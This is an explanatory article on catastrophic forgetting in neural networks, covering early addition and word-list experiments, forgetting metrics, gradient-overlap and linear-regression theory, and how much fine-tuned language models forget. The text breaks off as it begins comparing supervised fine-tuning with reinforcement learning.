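# Catastrophic forgetting in networks trained on successive domains, and private parameters as a way around it

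## Background: training one network on several domains in turn

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier data that occurs when a neural network trains on a different kind of data. A network that reads road signs well will often read them badly after training for a while on only photographs of flowers. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on one set of addition problems and then on another. They called the effect catastrophic because it was much worse than the forgetting seen in people, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). The field that studies the problem is called continual learning. Much of its work has used small image classifiers, but large language models have the problem too. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of research on these models, covers continued training on general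 text, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) and the later training that fits a model to people's preferences.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, most of them weights. Each unit of the network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and one more adjustable number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold. Writers often count the biases among the weights. Units form layers, and each layer feeds the next. Aljundi (2019), in *Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, writes a three-layer network as $f(x) = f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, where layer $l$ computes $f_l(x) = \phi(\theta_l x)$, $\theta_l$ is the layer's weights, and $\phi$ is the fixed curve. The toy network in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) has 42 weights and 10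 biases, while large language models have billions of weights.

Training needs examples with known answers and a loss, which is a single number for how far the network's outputs fall from those answers. With the examples fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. For every weight, the training program computes the derivative of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if this one weight went up a little, and then moves the weight the other way:

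$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\theta}$$

The learning rate $\eta$, often around 0.001, sets the size of the step. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* (2022) compares the loss to a parabola and training to a walk down its side, though the real surface has as many dimensions as there are weights. Computing the loss on all the examples before every step would take too long, so in practice each step uses a small random batch.

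The derivative therefore reflects only the examples in the batch. If the batch contains no road signs, the derivative doesn't measure how the step will affect the network's output on them. The step still affects that output, because an ordinary network uses all its parts on every picture and reserves none for a particular kind of input. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) treats this as a waste of computation and proposes a network in which a learned gate sends each input mainly through some of the parts. Without such a gate, a weight adjusted to suit a flower is also used, at its new value, on the next road sign.

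### Joint and sequential training

Suppose a company sells a phone app that names road signs. A year later it wants the app to read house numbers as well, and the year after that to name garden flowers. Public image collections exist for all three tasks, covering 43 categories of German traffic sign, ten digits and 102 kinds of flower. They are among the ten collections that Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) assembled in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*.

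In joint training, the company would draw every batch from all the pictures mixed together, so each step is a compromise between signs, house numbers and flowers. In sequential training, it would take the network already trained on signs and train it on house numbers alone, then on flowers alone. Both methods can use the same network and pictures and differ only in the order of the pictures. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn two datasets when training interleaves them, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

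Joint training can avoid forgetting, and companies often retrain from scratch on all their data, but this is expensive. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, put the training of some recent large models at more than 10,000 GPU days, a GPU day being one graphics processor running for a day. The old data are also often unavailable. Hospitals may not be free to share patient records, European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and company policy may close access to data after a few months. A household robot should learn its owner's rooms without sending pictures of them to the manufacturer, but it may have too little memory to keep them all.

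It is unclear, however, how often old data are really unavailable. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) argues that storage costs very little compared with computation, and that deleting samples is not enough to meet a company's privacy obligations. Yet of 77 conference papers that Verwimp and colleagues examined, all but three limited how much old data a method could store, and more than half did not mention computation costs. A company that can keep all its data also doesn't have to retrain from scratch when new data arrive. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), continuing to train the old model on all the old and new data matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with 2.7 times less computation.

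Training on the new data alone takes even less compute, and Verwimp and colleagues describe its effect on a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017. The model did poorly on newer articles, which contained terms such as "Covid-19" and "MeToo". Updating it on articles from 2018 and 2019 cut its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 10% on those two years but raised it by 5% on all the earlier ones, so the model became worse overall when every year was weighted equally.

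### Domains, tasks and three ways to set the test

The words "domain" and "task" cause confusion in this literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) defines a domain as the space that inputs come from and how often each kind of input occurs, and a task as the set of possible labels and the function that assigns them. By these definitions, naming the sign in a street photograph and outlining the pedestrians in it are two tasks in one domain, while naming signs by day and by night is one task in two domains. In practice, a new dataset usually brings both new inputs and new labels, as when a network trained on road signs is then trained on flowers. Rebuffi and colleagues use "domain" more broadly, to mean a dataset with its own kind of inputs and usually its own labels. Many other authors call this a task.

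*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three test-time settings. In the first, each input comes with a label identifying its domain. In the other two there is no label, and only in the third does the network have to work out which domain the input belongs to.

In task-incremental learning, the user of the app first taps "signs" or "flowers", so the network receives a domain label with the picture and only has to choose among the answers for that domain. In domain-incremental learning, the network receives no domain label but doesn't need one, because the possible answers are the same throughout. For example, the app learns to name signs in daylight and later the same signs in snow. "Domain" here has the narrow sense of different inputs with the same set of answers. In class-incremental learning, the network receives a picture from any domain,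 without a domain label, and has to choose among all 155 answers. It must therefore distinguish a digit from a daisy, even though it was never trained on the two together.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) measured how much the setting matters in *Three types of incremental learning*. They split the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, into five pairs, trained a network on one pair after another, and compared it with a network trained on all the digits together. Each figure is the final accuracy over all five pairs and 20 runs.

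| Setting | Question at test time | Sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The pair is known: which of its two digits is this? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | The pair is unknown: is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two questions, so 60.1% is only about 10 points better than chance. A network that classified the last pair correctly and the other four wrongly would score about 19.9%. Besides being given the label, the task-incremental network had separate output units for each pair, which also helped. On photographs of a hundred kinds of object, learned ten kinds at a time, the sequential network scored 61.4%, 18.4% and 7.7% in the same three settings, against 78.8%, 46.9% and 49.8% for joint training.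 A claim that a method prevents forgetting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three settings was used.

### Measuring what a network has lost

The usual measures all start from one table of accuracies. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on domain $j$, on test examples kept out of training, after the network has trained on domains 1 to $k$ in order. For the phone app the table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

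| Trained on | Road signs | House numbers | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 0.80 | – | – |
| then house numbers | 0.90 | 0.94 | – |
| then flowers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| *All three jointly* | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the last sequential row. With $T$ domains in all,

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

which comes to 0.65 here, against 0.92 for joint training. On its own this number hides a lot. As van de Ven and colleagues note in their 2024 chapter, a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that kept the old one perfectly and learned nothing since.

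Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, defined forgetting as the best accuracy the network ever had on a domain before the last round of training, minus what is left at the end, averaged over all domains but the last:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

Road signs fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and house numbers from 0.94 to 0.60, so $F = (0.40 + 0.34)/2 = 0.37$.

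Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compares the final accuracy with the accuracy straight after the domain's own turn:

$$B = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\big)$$

Backward transfer is negative when the network has forgotten and positive when later training helped. In the table, $B = (-0.30 - 0.34)/2 = -0.32$. The two measures disagree because performance on road signs improved from 0.80 to 0.90 while the network was learning house numbers. Speed-limit signs also contain digits. Backward transfer leaves out that gain and its later loss, so Chaudhry and colleagues took the maximum to include them. Such gains are rare in practice, and without them $F = -B$.

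An experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows why both average accuracy and a measure of loss are needed. They trained a small network on 20 versions of the handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle, with 1,000 examples per angle. After five passes over each version in sequence, average accuracy was 0.43 and backward transfer was −0.40. On the same data in shuffled order, the network reached 0.89. With a single pass over each version in sequence, average accuracy was higher, at 0.53, and backward transfer was only −0.08. The single-pass network lost less partly because it had learned less. Adding the loss back to the average gives an accuracy of about 0.61 right after training on each version, compared with about 0.81 for five passes.

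### Keeping the old and taking in the new

Setting a network's learning rate to zero would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Stephen Grossberg called this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network must be plastic enough to learn from new data and stable enough to keep what it has already learned. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) describe a scale with catastrophic forgetting at one end and what they call entrenchment at the other. In entrenchment, a network retains the items it learned first so strongly that it barely learns later ones. They connect this with the finding that people process words learned in early childhood faster than words learned later.

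Chaudhry and colleagues also measure the effect of too much stability, which they call intransigence. It is the accuracy joint training would reach on the newest domain minus the accuracy the sequential network reaches on it. For the flowers above, this is 0.88 − 0.85 = 0.03. Methods that reduce forgetting usually increase intransigence. They interpret this as a sign that either the network is full or the method uses its capacity poorly. Since joint training often fits all the domains into the same weights, the second explanation will often be right.

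The parameters of a network for several domains can be divided into shared weights $w$, used for every input, and private parameters $\alpha_d$, used only for inputs from domain $d$. Training on a new domain $d$ can then set $\alpha_d$ and leave $w$ and the other domains' private parameters unchanged. The notation is from Rebuffi and colleagues, who put most of their private parameters in adapters, small modules added to the network.

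## The first experiments, and how new training overwrites old knowledge

### Sums and word lists

The network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on addition had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes how it represented a sum. Each of the two digits had twelve input units, and four more represented the operation. A digit switched on three neighbouring units of its twelve. Zero used the first three, one used the second to the fourth, and so on, so consecutive digits shared two units. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+4 were therefore nearly the same, sharing five of their six active digit units, although the answers differ.

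McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 sums that contain a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two, and kept testing it on the ones. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the right number's pattern than to any other number's. Even by this lenient standard, the share of the ones sums it got right fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after a second. It was 20% by the fifth pass, 1% by the tenth, and zero by the fifteenth. The first passes through the twos disrupted even 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets. Yet the same kind of network learned addition without trouble when the training mixed all the sums together.

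McCloskey and Cohen based a second experiment on a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood. In that study, people learned a list of pairs, each a nonsense syllable with an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal". They then learned a second list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Their recall of the first list declined gradually as they practised the second. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two lists of this kind, with extra input units to indicate which list the answer should come from. At a stage where people still remembered about half of the first list, the network got almost none of it right, and its outputs resembled the answers from the second list.

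Those extra inputs were in effect a domain label, but they didn't protect the first list, because the network still used the same weights for both lists and training on the second list changed them. McCloskey and Cohen also tried changing the number of hidden units, the learning rate and the target values, training longer on the first list, and holding some of the weights fixed. None of these changes reduced the interference to a level like that seen in people.

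Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in a different test, in which a network was trained on items one after another and then had to recognise them. ("Connectionist" was the psychologists' word for neural-network models.) Small and large networks both lost well-learned items quickly as new ones came in. With more training, the networks also often got worse at distinguishing learned items from new ones, while people get better at this with practice.

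People can also show catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* reports that people who learned to move under changed physical conditions showed it in some versions of the experiment but seemed immune to it in others.

### Relearning what seemed lost

Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the problem was as general as it looked. They first repeated the addition experiment, this time with two sets of 16 sums that did not overlap. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five passes, so the basic result held. It also held with 13 or 25 hidden units instead of 50.

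Hetherington and Seidenberg then tested whether their network had really forgotten the ones. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had measured forgetting in the nineteenth century by how much faster people relearn old material than they learn new material, a difference known as savings. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained the network for 40 passes on the ones and then 40 on the twos, after which it got 12.5% of the ones right. Next they trained it on the ones again, mixed with sums that contain a three, which it had never seen. It got 86.3% of the ones right after three passes and 97.5% after five.

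The jump from 12.5% to 97.5% makes the savings look larger than they were. Over the same five passes the network did about equally well on the threes, so much of the fast recovery came from a general ability to learn new sums of this kind. The network did better on the ones only over a longer stretch of about 25 passes. That difference was statistically significant, and a fresh network learned the two sets equally easily, so the original network had kept some knowledge specific to the ones.

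A clearer case is a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words. After 20 rounds of training on "pint" alone, its error on "tint" had risen, because the two words are spelled almost the same but have different vowel sounds. Two rounds of training on "tint" then brought that error below its starting level.

If a little retraining restores so much, a schedule that keeps training on some old material should avoid most of the damage. Hetherington and Seidenberg tried one that gradually introduced new sums and dropped old ones, as a school arithmetic book does. The network still got 91% of the sums involving 1 right 35 passes after it had last trained on them. This was a fair criticism of the original experiment as a model of how children learn. Such a schedule helps less when the old data are unavailable, because a network can't retrain on "tint" if the word is no longer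 in the data. Savings in relearning also don't help a user who needs a correct answer before the network is retrained.

### Shared weights and overlapping activity

Training on 2+4 affects 1+4 because both sums use the same weights. Researchers in the early 1990s usually saw this sharing as also being the networks' main strength. A network that has learned some sums can often generalise to others, because the weights it adjusted for one sum are also used for the rest.

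French (1991) compared two extreme cases in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. A look-up table stores every item in its own place, so adding one never disturbs another, but the table is no use for items that haven't been entered. A network in which every input activates most of the hidden units can generalise, but it forgets. French concluded that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between the patterns of hidden activity, and proposed a way to measure that overlap.

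Activation overlap is the average, over the hidden units, of the activity that two inputs share. For each unit one takes the smaller of its two activations. Suppose there are four hidden units, and one input produces the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). Then the overlap is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1}{4} = 0.3$$

The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of zero. Each has an active hidden unit that is inactive in the other, so the weights from that unit to the output can change without affecting the network's output for the other input.

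French then tried to reduce the overlap with activation sharpening, which adds a step to ordinary training. For each example, it slightly raises the activations of the most active hidden units, lowers those of the others, and adjusts the incoming weights to match. With French's setting of 0.2, an activation of 0.9 rises to 0.92 and one of 0.2 falls to 0.16. After many repetitions, each input strongly activates a few units and leaves the rest nearly inactive. Gradient descent makes only small changes to the weights attached to nearly inactive units, so a new input mostly changes the weights of its few active units.

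The test network had eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. French trained it on eleven associations, then on a twelfth, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. Over twenty runs, the ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one hidden unit reduced this to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. With three units the figure rose to 175, and with four it was 326, about the same as with no sharpening.

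Two active units may have worked best because they allow enough distinct patterns. There are only eight ways to choose one active unit out of eight, too few for the eleven associations, but there are 28 ways to choose two. Activating more than two adds unnecessary overlap. French suggested a rule of this kind, but an experiment with eight hidden units and a dozen associations is weak evidence for it. Because the experiment measured relearning time, it shows that forgetting became shallower, but not that the old answers stayed correct.

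French reports in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* that sharpening failed on large data sets, because a few active units allow too few distinct patterns. He had also expected sharpening to harm generalisation, but it did not in simulations that Stephan Lewandowsky presented at the same workshop. Methods that gave each hidden unit a separate region of inputs did harm generalisation. Phil Hetherington reported that if a network had first trained on a large body of similar material, overlap fell without any special method and interference almost disappeared.

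French also noted that training a network on a single new input can wipe out everything it has learned, even when it is far below its theoretical storage limit. Overlap only loosely explains how this can happen, because it leaves out what the network has to learn from the new input. A short calculation accounts for both.

### What one step does to an old answer

Let $f(x; w)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$ for an input $x$, and suppose for simplicity that the output is a single number. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of derivatives of that output with respect to each weight. It records how strongly the output for $x$ depends on each of them. Now take one step of gradient descent on an example $x_B$ from a new domain B:

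$$\Delta w = -\eta \, e_B \, \nabla f(x_B)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e_B$ is the error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If the loss is half the squared error, $e_B$ is the output minus the right answer.

For a small step, the change in the output for an old input $x_A$ is each weight's change multiplied by the old output's sensitivity to that weight, all added up:

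$$\Delta f(x_A) \approx \nabla f(x_A) \cdot \Delta w = -\eta \, e_B \, \big[\nabla f(x_A) \cdot \nabla f(x_B)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the overlap of the two gradients, and the change in the old answer is proportional to it. The overlap is zero if the two outputs depend on different weights, because every product in the sum is then zero. It can also be zero when the outputs depend on the same weights, if the positive and negative products cancel.

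The formula also covers generalisation. When $x_A$ is another example of what the network is learning, overlap helps, because a step that improves the answer for one daisy improves it for the next. Interference occurs when the gradients overlap and the old output was already right. The size of the error matters as much as the overlap. If the network already gives the right answer on B, then $e_B$ is zero and training on B changes nothing. French reached the same conclusion from experiments, and told the workshop that forgetting was worst when overlap was high and the output error was large.

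If French's four hidden units feed a linear output unit, the gradient for the connecting weights is the list of hidden activations. The overlap of the two inputs' gradients is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.0 + 0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.96$, and the second input's gradient multiplied by itself gives 1.08. So a step that lowers the second input's output by 0.108 lowers the first input's output by 0.096, almost as much. The activation overlap is only 0.3 because it averages the third unit, on which both outputs mainly depend, with three units that hardly matter.

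Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, derived this relation for a simplified modern network in which only the last layer changes after the first task. Their version sums the product of overlap and error over all the new training examples, so an old answer can change only if its features overlap with those of some new example.

### What many steps do to the old loss

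The output for an old input can start to change at the first step, but the loss on domain A reacts more slowly. After training on A has finished, the weights are at or near a minimum of A's loss $L_A$. At a minimum the derivative of the loss is zero in every direction, so the first-order effect of a small move vanishes. What remains depends on the curvature. French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, write the old loss near its minimum $w_A$ as

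$$L_A(w_A + \Delta w) \approx L_A(w_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta w^{\top} H_A \, \Delta w$$

where $\Delta w$ is now the total change in the weights since training on A ended. $H_A$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how steeply A's loss curves upward in each direction. The damage to A is thus half the square of the weight change, measured through A's curvature.

When the network fits A exactly and the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is a sum of products of gradients, and the damage simplifies to

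$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \big(\nabla f(x_i) \cdot \Delta w\big)^2$$

with one term for each old example $x_i$. Each bracket is the change in one old output, as in the previous formula. So the two descriptions agree, and the loss on A rises by half the sum of the squared changes in A's outputs.

In French and Chater's approximation, the damage to A grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving ten times as far in the same direction does a hundred times the damage. Training on B alone does nothing to limit this, so the weights keep moving in the harmful direction as long as B's loss keeps falling. The damage also depends on the direction. A network with many more weights than examples has many directions in which A's loss is flat, and the weights could move a long way in these without harming A. Ordinary gradient descent has no mechanism for finding them, but a training method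 can add a penalty on weight changes that discourages movement in the steep directions. The approximation holds only near the old minimum and gets less accurate as the weights move away.

### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the process. Let the model be $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Domain A has one example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 1. Domain B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 0.

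A's input is (1, 1), so both weights affect the output equally, and gradient descent raises them together until they reach (0.5, 0.5). The output for A is then correctly 1, but the output for B is 0.5 when it should be 0. B's input is (1, 0), so only the first weight affects its output. Training on B lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5.

| Training | Weights | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
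|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B jointly | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The first weight changed by −0.5, which changed A's output by −0.5, cutting it in half. The curvature formula takes half the square of that change, which gives 0.125. Calculating A's loss directly at (0, 0.5) gives the same number.

In the last row, joint training finds the weights (0, 1), which solve both domains exactly, so the forgetting here is not due to a lack of capacity. To keep A right while lowering the first weight, training would have to raise the second weight by the same amount, but training on B's example alone leaves the second weight unchanged. A correction to the output that applied only to B would also solve both domains, since the shared weights could then stay at (0.5, 0.5).

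If B's input is instead (1, −1) and its answer is 1, the network trained on A outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it still has to learn B. Gradient descent raises the first weight and lowers the second by equal amounts, ending at (1, 0). Each weight has changed by 0.5, which is more total movement than before. Yet A's output is still 1 + 0 = 1, so the network has forgotten nothing. This is because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, which makes the overlap of their gradients zero. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor measure of forgetting unless one also knows the direction.

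### The geometry of learning tasks in turn

The example belongs to a class of models that Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed in full in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* The models are linear and have so many weights that each task, or domain, has infinitely many exact solutions. The researchers assume that at least one set of weights solves every task, and that training on a task continues until its error is zero. Gradient descent then moves the weights to the nearest solution to the current task.

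In the two-weight case, the solutions for A form the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and the solutions for B form the line $w_1 = 0$. The lines cross at the joint solution, (0, 1). Training on A moves the weights straight to the first line, and training on B then moves them straight to the second. Their distance from (0, 1) shrinks from 1 to 0.71 after training on A and to 0.5 after training on B, so training on B brings the weights closer to the joint solution while making A's answer worse. If the training keeps alternating, A's output after each turn on B is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, converging to 1.

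Evron and colleagues prove that the second of two tasks leaves the first intact, whatever the answers may be, exactly when every principal angle between the tasks' inputs is either 0 or 90 degrees. Principal angles are the natural angles between two sets of directions, and for single inputs they reduce to the ordinary angle. At 90 degrees there is no overlap. At 0 degrees the overlap is complete, but since some weights solve both tasks, the old solution already gives the right answers on the new one. Between (1, 1) and (1, 0) the angle is 45 degrees, and this turns out to be the worst case. For two tasks at an angle $\theta$, repeated in turn for $k$ rounds of training in all, the forgetting is at most

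$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

Forgetting is largest when the angle between the tasks is 45 degrees and each task has had one turn. After ten turns each, it is largest at about 13 degrees, because alternating between nearly identical tasks reduces the error very slowly. By then the maximum has fallen from 0.125 to about 0.009. Doan and colleagues had earlier concluded that forgetting rises steadily as tasks become more alike. Evron and colleagues attribute this conclusion to a loose upper bound, though it is nearly right for tasks that repeat many times.

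With more than two tasks, forgetting can be almost total. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which each task differs only slightly from the one before, but most are nearly at right angles to the final task. Training on each new task removes very little of the remaining distance between the weights and the joint solution. If the tasks turn through a right angle in a hundred equal steps, 98.8% of the original distance remains at the end. The weights then fit the final task and almost none of the earlier ones, although a single set of weights would have solved them all.

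### Random order

That construction depends on a carefully chosen order. If each task is instead drawn at random from a fixed collection, average forgetting shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The 2022 bound on this forgetting was proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of rounds, which is useless for a model with billions of weights. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a bound that falls as $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ after $k$ rounds, regardless of the number of weights. They also proved that forgetting falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt[4]{T}$ even if each of $T$ tasks comes only once, in random order.

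This weakens the 2022 result about near-total forgetting, since a random order rules it out for long sequences. But the bound shrinks slowly as tasks are added. Leaving constants aside, it reaches 0.1 only at 10,000 tasks, and for the phone app's three domains it is 0.76. A better bound exists for models with few spare dimensions, but large networks have many. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) shows that when tasks come at random with repetition, no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate than $1/k$, because some tasks may not have come up yet. These results also assume a random order, and a company that adds house numbers one year and flowers the next is not drawing its domains at random.

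### How similar the tasks are

Two experiments with seemingly contradictory results led Ramasesh and colleagues to the question of how similarity between tasks affects forgetting. In the first, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, and then either two other kinds of object or two kinds of animal. It forgot less when the second task also involved objects. In the other experiment, the network first learned four classes, two of animals and two of objects. When it then trained on two new kinds of object, its accuracy fell more on the old objects than on the old animals, so forgetting was worse for the classes more similar to the new ones.

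Ramasesh and colleagues' explanation was that forgetting is greatest when the network represents the old and new pictures as moderately similar. A network trained only to separate ships from trucks hasn't learned to represent animals differently from objects, so it represents all pictures fairly similarly, and animals fall at intermediate similarity. A network that has learned all four classes represents animals and objects quite differently, so training on objects hardly affects what it learned about animals. To test this, they gave a network a third answer, "other", while it was learning its first two classes, and trained it to give that answer for assorted other pictures. The network then represented unfamiliar pictures more differently and forgot less in later training. They also varied the similarity directly, by blending the first task's pictures with new ones, and again found the most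 forgetting at intermediate similarity.

The two-weight model and the networks agree, then, but a later theorem restricts the rule. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, considered two linear tasks with the same answers, where the second task's inputs are the first's after a random rotation. The rotation affects a fraction $\alpha$ of the dimensions, so $\alpha = 0$ means identical tasks and $\alpha = 1$ the least similar ones. A second quantity, $\beta$, is the fraction of the weights left over after subtracting the number of independent directions in the data. They derived the worst-case average forgetting for every combination of the two. When nearly all the weights are spare, it is

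$$\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^2$$

which is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.0625 halfway. When there are no spare weights it is simply $2\alpha$, and the least similar tasks are the worst.

Forgetting peaks for half-similar tasks only when a model has many spare weights. With ten weights for every independent direction in the data, their full formula still gives forgetting of 0.12 for the least similar tasks and 0.06 for half-similar ones. With a hundred weights per direction, forgetting drops to 0.01 for the least similar tasks but stays at 0.06 for half-similar ones. Past a certain point, making a model bigger therefore reduces forgetting between dissimilar tasks but not between half-similar ones. Goldfarb and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary networks trained on handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged. These figures can't be applied directly to language models, but the pattern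 is a reason to doubt that size alone will end forgetting.

All these results assume that some set of weights solves both tasks, but real domains can contradict each other. If A requires the answer 1 for the input (1, 1) and B requires −1 for the same input, the overlap is complete, the error is large, and learning B must destroy A. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which opposed tasks of this kind cause the most forgetting. "Similarity" thus covers both inputs and answers, and tasks with very similar inputs are safe only if their answers also agree.

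*Putting a Face to Forgetting* also describes a less obvious way to lose knowledge. A feature that was useful in the first task may be strongly active in the second but irrelevant to its answers. Training on the second task then reduces the network's reliance on that feature, and performance on the first task falls. In the two-weight example, the first input number contributes half of A's answer. It is also active in B, where the right answer is 0, so training on B sets its weight to 0. In the phone app, the colour red might help the network recognise stop signs, while house numbers come in every colour, including red. Training on house numbers would then reduce the network's reliance on red.

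The most recent theory drops the assumption that each task is learned to perfection. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) analyse training that passes over each task's data only once, for a broad class of losses with no false minima. In their upper bounds, a greater distance between two tasks' best weights never reduces forgetting. This does not contradict the earlier results on similarity, including the peak in the middle, because they note that an upper bound of this form cannot show such a peak. They also measure forgetting by how far the weights end up from the old task's best weights. By this measure, the move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) in the two-weight model would count as forgetting, although A's output stayed at 1. In their experiments with small networks, less data per task went with higher final accuracy and less forgetting, which fits the point that damage grows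 with the distance the weights travel.

### Which layers change

The formulas treat all weights alike, but in a deep network the new training damages some layers more than others. Ramasesh and colleagues trained image classifiers of three designs on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then on the other five. Each group of five had its own output units. They compared every layer's activity on the same pictures before and after the second round of training. Activity had changed a great deal in the layers near the output but hardly at all in those near the input.

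A change in activity may not be the cause of the forgetting, so the researchers also intervened in the weights. Freezing the lowest layers during the second round made little difference to how well the network learned the new classes, so these layers hadn't needed to change. After the second round, the researchers also reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first. Resetting the highest layers, except for the output units, restored much of the accuracy on the old classes, far more than resetting the same number of low layers did.

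The lower layers also stayed fairly stable when the pictures changed but the labels did not. In this test the network sorted pictures into broad categories, and the second round of training used different members of the same categories. The network could again learn the second set with its lower layers frozen. These experiments all used related sets of small photographs, for which the same edges and textures are likely to be useful. A domain with quite different inputs, such as sensor readings, might need other low-level features.

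Two common remedies, replaying old examples and penalising changes to important weights, both worked by keeping the higher layers more stable. Ramasesh and colleagues also give an example in which the old answers survive even though the higher layers change by an arbitrarily large amount, because the changes are at right angles to the directions the old task uses.

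## How much today's pretrained models forget

The networks in the early experiments had learned little beyond what a researcher had just taught them. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its developer then usually fine-tunes it to follow instructions. If a company fine-tunes it again, for example on legal documents, the model could lose any of its earlier skills. Nobody can test all of them, so researchers use a few standard benchmarks as a sample.

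Training on even a small task can make a model forget a great deal. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) compares two ways of training Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a small correction to the weight matrices.

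| Test | Original model | After full fine-tuning on RTE | After LoRA on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 81.9% | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9% | 25.5% | 65.7% |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 43.9% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.2% | 7.5% | 78.9% |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 59.1% | 0% | 59.2% |

Full fine-tuning gained seven points on RTE and left the model at about chance on the first two general tests, which offer four answers per question. The zero for programming is doubtful evidence of forgetting, because a model trained heavily on very short answers may give one to a programming problem too, and would then score zero even if it could still program.

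### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce fixed answers that people or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

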